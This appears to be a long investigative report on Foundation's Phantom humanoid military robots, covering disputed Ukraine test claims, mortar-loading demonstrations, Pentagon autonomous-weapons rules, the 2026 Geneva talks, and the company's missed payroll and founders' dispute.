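Foundation said it delivered two Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine in February 2026 for supply and reconnaissance tests. A humanoid working near a real front line would have been much better evidence for the company than a research contract. By November, the Ukrainian defence-technology organisation Brave1 and a journalist who travelled with the team had both contradicted Foundation's account, and one of the company's founders had partly withdrawn it.

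### The Ukraine claim

Foundation told TIME magazine about the delivery on 10 March, according to UNITED24 Media's *Humanoid Robot Soldiers Have Arrived in Ukraine*. Levytska (2026), also relying on TIME, reported in *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company* that the robots would first support reconnaissance at the front and that Phantom could operate pistols, shotguns and M-16 rifles. On 3 April, Semafor reported that tests had begun.

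By the end of May, the claims had grown. Pathak told CNBC that testing had proved the MK-1 could pick up supplies in places where soldiers now risk their lives, according to The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots*. The article also describes the tests as backed by the US government, with Ukrainian officials taking part. The company called the pilot the first known deployment of humanoids in a combat theatre. Pathak was more cautious in *This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers*, where he said he didn't want to "overstate" it.

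Focal News reported in November that Craig Smith, the journalist who travelled with the team, said they never crossed the border, and that Brave1 confirmed no demonstrations had taken place. LeBlanc then wrote in an email that he "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo". The Yemeni news site Almontasaf (2026) cites an independent journalist and podcast host, evidently Smith, as saying that the robots got no further than the Polish border. It also reports that a company official, when questioned, said only that Foundation had held a demonstration somewhere, and withdrew an earlier claim that the company had shown its robots to a Ukrainian government organisation.

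| Foundation's claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| It delivered two robots to Ukraine in February | Smith said they never crossed the border |
| It ran tests with Ukrainian officials | Brave1 said no demonstrations took place, and LeBlanc's email concedes the point |
| The tests proved that the MK-1 can pick up supplies | There are no known results, and the MK-1 that the BBC saw in June reportedly had no battery |

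LeBlanc's email is the most damaging evidence against the original story, because he had every reason to defend that story. He conceded that there was no demonstration, but he did not concede Smith's further claim that the robots stayed in Poland. Brave1 isn't hostile to combat humanoids, since it has begun to fund Ukrainian companies that want to build them. Those companies could compete with Foundation, which gives Brave1 a slight conflict of interest, but Smith had no obvious one.

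Most likely, no Phantom did any work in Ukraine. Foundation doesn't appear to have named a Ukrainian unit that tested the robot or published footage with a date and location, either of which would show that a test took place. A private test with a Ukrainian unit remains possible.

The robot's condition makes the original claim harder to believe. The BBC visited Foundation in June, four months after the supposed tests. According to Humanoid Guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*, a summary of the BBC's report, the MK-1 had no battery and no protection from dust or water, and couldn't get up after a fall. Other accounts describe a short battery life rather than no battery, so the BBC may have seen a robot that ran on cable power indoors. Either way, a soldier would have had to walk into danger to lift the 80-kilogram robot each time it fell.

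The correction spread slowly. On 13 November, Fox News still reported a deployment. Four days later, Wilkins wrote that the two robots had gone to the front and reportedly performed reconnaissance. On 24 November, InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) credited the Ukrainian tests with showing Foundation that its robots needed stronger joints, longer running time and the ability to stand up again. These improvements are sensible, but the company could have learned that they were needed without testing in Ukraine, for example when a robot fell in its own office.

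### Blocks, pushes and a mortar

Reporters have seen Phantom in person several times. In 2025, Jesse Orrall of CNET controlled an MK-1 with a virtual-reality headset at Foundation's headquarters, as he described in *Humanoid robots headed to war*. The teleoperation showed that the robot could follow a person's movements, but not that it could choose its own. In November 2025, Foundation brought an MK-1 to Newsweek's offices, and Miller concluded that there was "still a ways to go".

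In June 2026, the BBC's reporter watched an MK-1 handle children's blocks and walk around a room while Pathak pushed it to show that it could keep its balance. Pathak said the company needed data from the robot "just interacting with its environment", according to Hiru News. Blocks are a reasonable choice for this because they are light and nothing breaks if the robot drops them. The pushes tested the balance software against one person's force on a flat floor. Loose bricks are a much harder test because they move when the robot steps on them.

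Foundation held its best-known demonstration near Las Vegas in June, and it involved a mortar, a short tube that fires shells at a steep angle. *矽谷新創推武裝機器人上戰場 引發軍事AI倫理爭議* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, dates a video of Phantom loading a mortar to May, so there may have been two sessions, or one of the dates is wrong.

A person can easily load a mortar by hand. The loader holds the shell tail first over the mouth of the tube and lets go. The shell slides down and strikes a pin at the bottom, which fires it, so the loader has to move clear at once. The hard part for a robot is lining up the heavy shell with a tube only slightly wider than the shell, and then releasing it cleanly.

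According to Almontasaf, the video shows Phantom slowly receiving a shell and dropping it at the muzzle. Somebody else had evidently fetched the shell, so Phantom didn't have to walk, find the ammunition or pick it up. It isn't clear how much of the arm's movement an operator controlled.

Focal News reported that during a visit in July, the MK-1 tried to load a shell and hadn't succeeded after 15 minutes. A trained crew with an 81-millimetre mortar can sustain about 15 rounds a minute. The video suggests that the robot can sometimes load a shell, but the July attempt seems to be the only Phantom demonstration with a published time, and the company couldn't edit what its visitor saw.

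The photographs have also appeared without their context. On 25 July, ntv's *Eric Trumps humanoide Kampfroboter kommen näher* (2026) ran a picture, labelled "Test with Ukrainian military", of an MK-1 loading a mortar. A reader would naturally assume it was taken in Ukraine.

Phantom doesn't appear to have fired a gun in any public demonstration. In July, Pathak told WIRED that the company was exploring "some kinetic things", meaning weapons, and would probably unveil something within a couple of months. Foundation presented the MK-2 in November. According to InternetUA, the company was still focusing its military work on logistics, though it didn't rule out armed versions if the US military asked for them.

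InternetUA gives the MK-2's payload as 91 kilograms, the third figure reported so far. That is 200 pounds, the same as the robot's own weight according to Focal News, so somebody may have confused the two. Foundation says its new control system, Cortex II, may need only 60 human demonstrations to learn a task. If that is true, an army could teach the robot a new job in a day or two. It would then have to test how often the robot gets the job right, and Foundation doesn't appear to have published a success rate for any task.

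### Homeland Security, the Marines and Israel

Foundation has described several other government bodies as likely customers. LeBlanc told TIME in March that the company was in "very close contact" with the Department of Homeland Security about patrols on the southern US border, according to Defense Mirror's *American Humanoid Robots to Battle Russian Soldiers on Ukrainian Frontline*. In August, *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that the federal government was meeting humanoid makers but that any contracts were still some way off. That month, the department told Fox News that it had no pilot project or active prime contract with Foundation.

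This was a sales pitch, and there is no sign that a Phantom ever walked along the border in a demonstration for officials. The border would have been a poor place to show the MK-1, which isn't dustproof and would have had to cover long distances in the heat.

The Marine Corps trial, in which Phantoms would learn to place explosives on doors, was still planned when TIME wrote about it in March, and nobody appears to have confirmed that it has happened. It would be a useful test, because a breaching charge can be light enough for an MK-1 to carry and the task has a clear result. Marines could record how long the robot took to reach the door, whether it put the charge in the right place and how often an operator had to take over. They could also run the same test with a tracked bomb-disposal robot, which already has an arm.

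No other account supports the claim in Open Magazine's June article, *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?*, that Foundation was trialling armed Phantoms with the US military and in Ukraine. The Next Web noted in the spring that no humanoid had ever fired a weapon in a conflict.

The most recent foreign prospect is Israel. *Eric Trump's Humanoid Robots To Be Used In Gaza Genocide* (Johnstone, 2026), a newsletter article strongly opposed to using the robots in Gaza, quotes LeBlanc telling the Financial Times that he had met senior Israeli military officials in September and toured tunnels with an MK-1. He said the two sides were discussing up to 1,000 Phantoms to patrol Hamas tunnels beneath Gaza and potentially fight there. At the reported price of $150,000 each, 1,000 Phantoms would cost $150 million.

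Tunnels are one of the better places to use a robot because they are extremely dangerous for soldiers. But they are also dark, which makes it hard for a robot with ordinary cameras to see, and they block the radio signals that an operator needs. The quoted passage comes entirely from LeBlanc, and it is unclear from it whether the MK-1 walked through the tunnels or only posed in them.

### The argument for a human shape

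Pathak and LeBlanc start from the usual argument for humanoids, that stairs, doors, vehicles and tools already fit people, so an army wouldn't need a different robot for each job. Hiru News reported that Pathak's list of jobs included picking up supplies, reconnaissance, inspecting hazards and recovering equipment or casualties, as well as fighting.

LeBlanc also argues that robots don't get tired or frightened, and he expects them to show more restraint than teenage recruits under stress, according to The Independent (Uganda). He says sending them would also reduce the political damage from casualties. He told TIME that a Phantom could confuse the enemy because it gives off heat much as a person does.

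Pathak imagines hundreds of thousands of humanoids forming a ground force to match the drones overhead, and argues that the West has to keep up with China. He hopes each robot will eventually cost less than $20,000, according to the BBC's report on its June visit.

Some of these arguments are much stronger than others. A humanoid robot can spare a soldier's life, but so can an uncrewed cart. The claim that robots can work continuously doesn't fit the MK-1, and even the MK-2 is only meant to run for about six hours on a battery. A cheap vehicle with a heater can also confuse the enemy by imitating a person's heat, and its loss would matter little.

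Stairs and rubble are a better argument for legged robots. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that infantry can climb, jump and wade across obstacles in ways that ground robots still can't match, and that "not all enemy strongpoints are built at the end of paved driveways". RAND still expects ground robots to have their greatest effect in supporting roles for the foreseeable future.

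That is a good argument for legs, though not necessarily for two of them. A quadruped can also climb stairs and is much harder to knock over. A robot doesn't have to be a humanoid to have hands either, since bomb squads put arms on tracked robots. A humanoid is clearly better only for a job that needs legs and two hands at once in a space too narrow for a bigger machine, such as carrying a long box of ammunition up a staircase.

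Scott Patterson, who served 11 years in the Marines and now runs a laundry-robot startup, thinks firing a mortar doesn't require a humanoid. After watching the video, he told Focal News, "You just make an auto turret." Armies already have vehicle-mounted mortars with machinery to help load them. The video didn't show Phantom walking to the truck for more shells, which a turret couldn't do.

Giuseppe Loianno, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, objects mainly to the timetable. He thinks the gap between what the market expects and what the technology can do will last "a decade or even more", rather than two or three years. According to The Next Web, Foundation wants its robots on American front lines within 18 months.

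Loianno may be too pessimistic about factory work, which Foundation first wanted Phantom to do. Mercedes-Benz, for example, has tried Apollo, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik, in its factories. But most humanoid makers have only recently begun to test and deploy their robots even in controlled places such as factories and warehouses, and humanoids have had no noticeable effect on any battlefield, according to Almontasaf.

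Mistakes also matter much less in a factory. Suppose a humanoid fails once in every 20 attempts. In a factory, a worker can pick up the dropped part and restart the robot. Near the front, a failure may leave the robot lying in the open with the ammunition it was carrying. Better AI will reduce failures, but it won't waterproof a joint or enlarge a battery, so the software could be ready for war some years before the hardware is.

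### What Ukraine's ground robots already do

While Foundation was describing tests that apparently never took place, Ukraine's wheeled and tracked vehicles were doing the same jobs every day. They ran 25,143 missions in August, about 811 a day, which is more than the three-month total President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had given for drones and robots. That total was a little over 22,000 missions, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), published in April.

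By May, ground robots handled roughly 80% of Ukraine's front-line logistics, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), and the defence ministry wanted 100%. The same month, the Telegraph reported that Ukraine was calling in 25,000 robots, in an article listed in RUSI's *Ukraine calls in 25,000 robots to be front-line ‘cavalry’* (2026).

In the summer of 2025, Ukrainian forces stormed an enemy position and took prisoners using only ground robots and drones, which George Washington University describes as a first. The Third Separate Assault Brigade now wants drones and robots to replace a third of its soldiers. Small Wars Journal reported that a single vehicle costing $10,000 to $30,000 held another position that would otherwise have needed infantry.

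Ukrainian soldiers also change their machines quickly. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine’s soldiers cracked problem US chased for 30 years*, reported that they had built a drone system that carries a ground robot, the Desantnyk, and drops it behind Russian lines. The system went from idea to combat in ten days. Delivery by air also avoids much of the terrain problem, since the robot doesn't have to climb over rubble on the way.

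These vehicles run out of battery and ammunition, and training operators is harder than it looks, according to Small Wars Journal. Buildings and tree lines interrupt the control signal, and a robot that loses its link drops out of the mission. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine is first country to fund combat humanoid robots* argues that this problem will be twice as bad for a machine that also has to balance on two legs. That may be a little overstated, because a humanoid's own software can keep it upright without a radio link.

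Ukraine hasn't dismissed humanoids. Brave1's grant supports domestic developers but doesn't commit the country to deploying what they build. In *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, Amir (2026) expected simpler, wheeled machines to arrive first because of short-term costs and the limits of the technology.

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, wants to move faster. In September he set a goal of getting "humanoid-like" robots into battle within six months and carrying out an assault with no foot soldiers within a year, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots*. The first deadline falls at the end of March 2027. "Humanoid-like" could include a torso and two arms on tracks, which would be much easier to build in that time than a robot that can walk over rubble. Fedorov's plan gives some support to Pathak's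 view that armies will want robots with hands, but there are no results yet.

### A supply run over rubble

An invented example shows where each type of robot would be useful. Suppose soldiers in the cellar of a ruined house need 120 kilograms of water, food and ammunition from a drop-off point one kilometre away. If every machine moves at one metre per second, a round trip takes about 33 minutes. The tracked vehicle's payload and endurance are assumptions, and its price range is the one Small Wars Journal gave for the vehicle that held a position.

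| | Phantom MK-1 | Phantom MK-2, as announced | Vision 60 quadruped | Tracked vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | 20 kg | 91 kg | 10 kg | 200 kg |
| Round trips needed | 6 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Total time | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Endurance | No published figure | About 6 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| Price | About $150,000 | Long-term target under $20,000 | Probably well below the $464,000 average for the armed version with support | $10,000 to $30,000 |

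The number of trips matters more than the time, because an enemy drone can attack on every crossing. If each one-kilometre crossing carries a 5% risk of losing the robot, the tracked vehicle has about a 90% chance of finishing the job and returning. The MK-1 has to make 12 crossings, so its chance is 54%. The expected loss is about $2,000 for a $20,000 tracked vehicle and $69,000 for the MK-1.

If the MK-2 met its targets, it would do much better. It would have an 81% chance of finishing, and at $20,000 it would cost about as much as the tracked vehicle. Foundation's case therefore depends heavily on cutting the reported price by almost seven-eighths. The company says it has halved the cost of materials and parts for the MK-2, which is progress but still far short of the reduction it needs.

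Now suppose a collapsed wall blocks the last 30 metres. The tracked vehicle can bring everything to the wall in one trip but can't climb over it. A legged robot could shuttle the supplies from there. At half a metre per second, the MK-1 would need 12 minutes of walking and the Vision 60 24 minutes, both short enough to be practical. The MK-1 carries more, but it can't get up if it slips on the bricks, while quadrupeds such as Spot can right themselves.

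Somebody also has to unload the vehicle. A basic Vision 60 has no arm, so a soldier would have to leave the cellar and strap each load to its back. A humanoid could lift the boxes off by itself while everyone stayed under cover. Phantom's shape would help most with this part of the job, but the task depends on its hands, which in July couldn't get a shell into a mortar in 15 minutes.

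## Who decides when a robot may fire: rules and arguments to November 2026

The Pentagon's main rules for robots that can fire weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive would cover a Phantom armed with a rifle, but it doesn't cover unarmed machines, such as a Phantom carrying water, whether a person or software steers them. It allows weapons that choose their own targets and doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

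### What the directive requires

Ash Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, and the Pentagon replaced it in January 2023. Its main distinction is who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous one may attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, although its software can find candidates, track them and time the shot. For example, the operator may select a particular column of tanks, but not every tank of a given model.

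The same armed robot can therefore fall into different categories depending on how the military intends to use it:

| Invented order | Who selects the target | Category | Senior approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Follow this man and fire when you have a clear shot" | Operator | Semi-autonomous | No |
| "Fire at anyone with a rifle on this floor" | Robot | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| "Shoot down drones attacking this occupied base", with an operator able to intervene | Robot | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |

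All of these weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment in advance by choosing the building, the time limit and the type of target before switching the robot on. A robot that then fires six times in 20 minutes without a person confirming each attack can still comply, provided that it has the necessary approvals and stays within those limits. The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't appear in the directive. When the Pentagon released it in 2023, an official said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

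The think tank CNAS (2023) called the "appropriate levels" wording a centrepiece of the American position in UN talks. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the wording ambiguous. There is a practical reason for flexibility, since people have far less time to decide whether to fire when a gun is defending a base against a swarm of drones than when a robot is searching a house. But without a definition of "appropriate", it is hard to show that any particular weapon breaks the rule.

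### Senior approval and the exemptions

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

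At the first stage, the officials check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. At the second, they check test results, operator training and whether engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon that doesn't work as intended. A substantial change in the software, the targets or the surroundings requires new approvals, so an autonomous robot approved to destroy vehicles in a desert would need them before it could be used against gunmen in apartment blocks.

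Testing and experiments don't count as fielding, and formal development normally begins only after a preliminary design review. A startup can therefore build and demonstrate an autonomous weapon before approval for either formal development or fielding, so a demonstration isn't evidence that the weapon has been approved.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend occupied bases, crewed vehicles or deployed uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment, such as incoming drones. The exemptions also cover weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, which could include jamming. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review. None of the exemptions for autonomous weapons covers one that picks out people, so a humanoid that chose which people to shoot would need both approvals, although the deputy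 defence secretary can waive that requirement in cases of urgent military need.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is the easiest to stretch. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only policy and doctrine keep them semi-autonomous. A robot that tracks a person and requests permission to fire may need only one software setting changed to fire without permission.

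The directive also binds only the Pentagon. It doesn't apply to the CIA, law enforcement or border control, according to *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic. If the Department of Homeland Security bought armed Phantoms for the southern border, as Foundation might like, it wouldn't need to carry out any of these reviews.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

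The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public one. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can control, but doesn't specify what should change in the approval process.

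Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, warned that a rushed rewrite of the policy could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he also warned that an enemy could trick a poorly tested weapon into hitting an ally's troops or civilians, in the hope that the ally would then restrict American bases. DefenseScoop also reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through its reviews, so outsiders can't judge how strict the reviews are.

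Congress may set its own rules. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. The provision will become law only if the final bill includes it.

The Pentagon may also be short of people to apply whatever rules emerge. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 posts by February. That office doesn't approve weapons, but the officials who do must check them against the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy.

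### The robot makers' pledge

Some companies have set stricter limits for themselves. On 6 October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots, according to Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022). The pledge also covers their software, and the companies added, "we will not support others to do so", according to Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022).

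The companies were concerned about robots that anyone can buy and that can reach places where people live and work. They wrote in their letter that arming such machines "raises new risks of harm and serious ethical issues" (quoted in Fortune, 2022). They accepted existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce the law, according to ZME Science's *Major tech companies pledge against robot weaponization*. They also promised to try to stop customers from arming the robots, but it was unclear how.

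Ghost Robotics, the main supplier of robot dogs to US forces, didn't sign the pledge. Its chief executive at the time, Jiren Parikh, had told TechCrunch that the company wouldn't dictate how government customers used its machines. Most American trials of armed quadrupeds used Ghost's Vision 60, so the pledge had little effect on them. Unitree signed, yet an armed Unitree robot appeared on Chinese state television. The company either broke its promise or, more likely, couldn't control what buyers did.

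A manufacturer could try to enforce the pledge with a remote lock that disables an armed robot. It would then have trouble selling to the Pentagon, because Trump's memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company can switch off an AI system that troops depend on.

Foundation began 18 months after the pledge and rejects the idea behind it. It wants to sell the same general-purpose humanoid to factories and armies, and LeBlanc wants Phantom to use any weapon a person can. Humanoids also make the pledge harder to interpret, because one with good enough hands could pick up an ordinary rifle, whereas somebody has to bolt a gun to a robot dog. That will eventually be a problem for Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit.

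### Foundation's and Scout AI's positions on human control

In late 2025, Foundation described a division of labour in which a human operator decides whether to fire. A Phantom that worked only this way wouldn't need the senior reviews. Foundation doesn't appear to have described any case in which a Phantom could fire without confirmation, or said what an armed one would do if it lost contact.

Two of its ambitions would make that policy harder to follow. In the Gaza tunnels that LeBlanc has discussed, the operator's decision often couldn't reach the robot unless the robot trailed a cable or the army installed relays. The huge humanoid force that Pathak imagines would strain its operators. One operator might handle firing decisions for 20 robots on a quiet day, but if ten of them met the enemy at once and each decision took five seconds, the last robot would wait 50 seconds. An army would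 be tempted to let robots fire without waiting for the operator.

Scout AI has advertised a "fully autonomous" strike mission. Its account of the February 2026 demonstration mentions the commander's approval of the plan but no second approval before the drones struck. This is the closest either company has come to describing an attack without final confirmation.

The directive would classify such a mission according to the commander's order. If the commander had selected one particular truck, the drones could count as semi-autonomous. If the order was to find and destroy any truck of a certain type, they would be autonomous, even though a person had approved the plan. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat targeting software as a weapon in its own right. That would clearly bring Scout AI's Fury, which directs other companies' drones, under the rules.

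### An armed robot loses its radio link

A hypothetical case shows why the details matter. A soldier is steering a quadruped armed with a rifle through a three-storey house, where a family may be hiding. On the top floor, the robot's camera shows a gunman, and the soldier selects him as a target. The gunman then steps behind a wall, and the radio link fails. The robot's software needs a rule for what to do next.

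| Choice | Risk to people | Military usefulness | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and lock the weapon | Very little risk of a wrongful shot, but a soldier may have to retrieve the robot | The search ends, and the enemy may capture the rifle | Permitted |
| Withdraw with the weapon locked | Little risk, though the robot may startle people on the stairs | The robot survives, but the enemy learns that jamming drives it away | Permitted |
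| Continue, and fire only at the selected gunman | The robot may shoot the wrong man, or a man who has surrendered | It can finish the fight the soldier began | Probably semi-autonomous, with no senior review |
| Continue, and select new targets | Highest risk, because nobody can intervene | Jamming no longer protects the enemy | Autonomous, with two senior approvals |

The 2023 directive has no specific rule for a lost link. It lists "communications degradation" and jamming among the causes of failure, and requires designers to reduce the chance and consequences of unintended attacks to acceptable levels. A weapon that can't keep an attack within the intended time and area must stop the attack or request more input from an operator. Without a link, the robot can't request input, so it would have to stop. But the directive wouldn't automatically forbid a robot still within those limits from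 continuing.

The third choice is the most troubling because it can avoid senior review. The soldier selected the gunman, but a minute later the robot has to decide whether the man coming out from behind the wall is the same person and whether he is still fighting. It could mistake the father of the family for the gunman. This danger would be smaller if the soldier's selection expired after a short time, perhaps a few seconds.

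In a house that may contain civilians, the best default is probably for the robot to withdraw with its weapon locked. It could also finish searching with its rifle locked and bring back the video, which would preserve much of its value as a scout. An army fighting in a building it knows has no civilians might reasonably accept more risk.

### The arguments for and against

The best argument for armed robots is that they save soldiers' lives, for example by going through a door first. A remotely controlled robot already provides most of this benefit. Letting the robot choose its own targets adds protection mainly when the control link fails or the fight is too fast for an operator.

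Robots might also save civilians. Trump's memorandum similarly claims that AI can help the military carry out precise operations with less harm to civilians. A soldier who sees a man turn with a dark object in his hand may have less than a second to decide whether to shoot, and waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait for a clearer view of the object, but only if its owners are willing to lose it and no soldiers are relying on it for protection. The extra time is also of little use if the robot's software can't tell a phone from a pistol.

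The main technical objection to armed robots is that they may misidentify people. Suppose that 20 people are in a building, two of them fighters, and the software classifies each person correctly 95% of the time. On average it will identify 1.9 fighters and mistake 0.9 civilians for fighters, so about a third of the people it marks as targets will be civilians. Defenders of armed robots can fairly reply that frightened, exhausted soldiers also make terrible mistakes, and that a robot only has to do better than they do. That is the right comparison, but nobody appears to have published a test comparing Phantom or the armed robot dogs with soldiers. A software error can also recur in every robot that runs the same program.

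Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists accountability among its objections. If a robot kills a child, the commander can blame the software, the programmer can blame the commander's orders, and the manufacturer can point out that the weapon passed its tests. The Pentagon answers that its personnel remain responsible for the AI they use, and that anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must follow the law of war. This establishes who has a duty to be careful, but a court might still be unable to convict anyone, since a commander who reasonably trusted an approved weapon may have committed no crime.

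Critics also fear that governments will go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers die. In November 2025, a UN General Assembly committee adopted a resolution that warned of "lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts", as quoted in Salisbury CND's *UNGA passes resolution on use of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). LeBlanc largely agrees, but counts the reduced political damage from casualties as an advantage. That could be true for a democracy defending an ally against invasion, but the invader could also go to war more readily, and people in the country where the robots fight would still die.

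### The Geneva agreement of 21 November 2026

Governments have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries then proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control.

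On 21 November, after a week of talks in Geneva, governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. The rules they propose over those two years could be legally binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal in 2026. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

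About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Russia's opposition weakened the final agreement, and advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia for obstructing the talks. According to ABC News, Russia, like the United States, wants more freedom to develop such weapons.

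The convention works by consensus, so the United States or Russia could still block a binding text in 2028. Supporters could negotiate a separate treaty without them, as other governments did in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. Neither country has joined the mine treaty.

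## Foundation's unpaid wages and founders' lawsuit, August to December 2026

Foundation, one of the few robot makers to argue openly for arming humanoids, ran short of cash in August 2026 and stopped paying its staff on time in the autumn. By early December, Pathak was the only one of its three founders still there. Most of the public evidence comes from lawsuits by people who say Foundation owes them money and from three CNBC reports, which relied heavily on unnamed people familiar with the company.

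### From a late payday to lost health insurance

In August, Foundation didn't have enough cash for one of its payrolls. It paid employees about two days late, after an existing investor provided a bridge loan, according to EconoTimes' *Foundation Employees Had Not Received Wages as of Nov. 14* (2026). A bridge loan keeps a company going for a short time until a larger investment arrives, which had not happened by autumn.

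Foundation last paid its staff on time on 15 October. It missed the next payday, 30 October, and employees were still waiting when CNBC published its first report on 14 November, according to Economy Media's *Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup Foundation Misses Payroll, CNBC Says* (2026). The company had kept hiring through its troubles, and CNBC said in its second report, on 22 November, that some new workers had never received their full pay, according to Faisal's *Eric Trump-Backed Humanoid Startup Foundation Loses Staff Health Benefits* (2026).

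On the evening of Friday 20 November, Foundation told employees in a memo that their health insurance had ended, retroactive to October. Anyone who had seen a doctor since then might not be insured for it. Foundation said it was signing up a new provider. For November, it offered cover under COBRA, a federal law that lets workers stay on an employer's plan if they pay the premiums, and promised to reimburse them. Employees who had gone a month without wages would therefore have had to pay the premiums upfront and rely on Foundation to repay them.

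Foundation blamed the disruption on Rippling, the company that administered its pay and benefits. Rippling told CNBC that it warns clients that can't meet their payroll and benefit obligations for several months, and then drops them. Rippling's explanation fits the missed paydays much better than Foundation's, although Rippling has a reputation to protect.

Faisal reports that human resources staff also warned employees they would lose their jobs if they asked California to recover their wages. California law forbids employers from punishing workers for making such wage claims, so the warning could expose Foundation to further claims.

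By 24 November, employees risked missing a third pay cycle in a row, according to IBTimes UK's *Crisis at Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup as Workers Lose Health Insurance* (2026). CNBC reported on 3 December that Foundation had since paid a month of back wages but missed November's payroll for most workers, according to Faisal's *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit as CEO Fires Co-Founder* (2026). The October dates suggest that Foundation pays twice a month. If so, the back pay probably covered the two earlier missed paydays, and most of the staff began December owed half a month's wages.

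### The $4.6 million loan to Pathak

While the staff waited, CNBC reported that Pathak had borrowed $4.6 million from Foundation. People familiar with the matter said he had used it to buy a home. According to property records, a company whose only listed principal was Pathak paid the same amount in October 2025 for a home in Sausalito, just north of San Francisco.

Economy Media dates the loan to 2024 and Faisal dates it to 2025, although both cite CNBC. Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026) reports that the court papers in LeBlanc's case give August 2025, when Pathak was the only board member and authorised the loan himself. That date is almost certainly right, because it falls two months before the house purchase. A loan in 2024 would also have taken about two-fifths of the $11 million Foundation had raised by then.

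Foundation is private, so it isn't subject to the federal law that bars companies listed on American stock exchanges from making personal loans to their executives. But a sole director who lends himself company money has no colleague to refuse him or insist on fair terms. The interest rate and repayment date don't appear to be public.

Pathak has described the money as a short-term loan and told staff it is unrelated to the company's cash problems. He has also said he put his own money into Foundation and draws only a nominal salary. He didn't respond to CNBC's requests for comment before its first report.

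Pathak's claim that the loan is unrelated is hard to accept in full. If Foundation had 100 employees who each cost $150,000 a year, a half-month payroll would be $625,000, and $4.6 million would cover seven. Repayment would probably have paid the staff through the autumn. It wouldn't have funded the business plan, which needed hundreds of millions of dollars, so he has a point if he means that Foundation would have run short of money eventually anyway.

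LeBlanc alleges that Pathak didn't disclose the loan to investors, or mention it when they discussed the company's debts during fundraising. Economy Media notes other outlets' reports that existing investors knew about it. Both accounts could be true if Pathak told existing investors but not prospective ones. The fundraising documents should show what he told prospective investors.

### LeBlanc's dismissal and lawsuit

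LeBlanc, then Foundation's president, wanted Pathak to repay the loan to ease the cash shortage. He asked the company's in-house lawyer for the loan documents, and on 25 November Pathak dismissed him.

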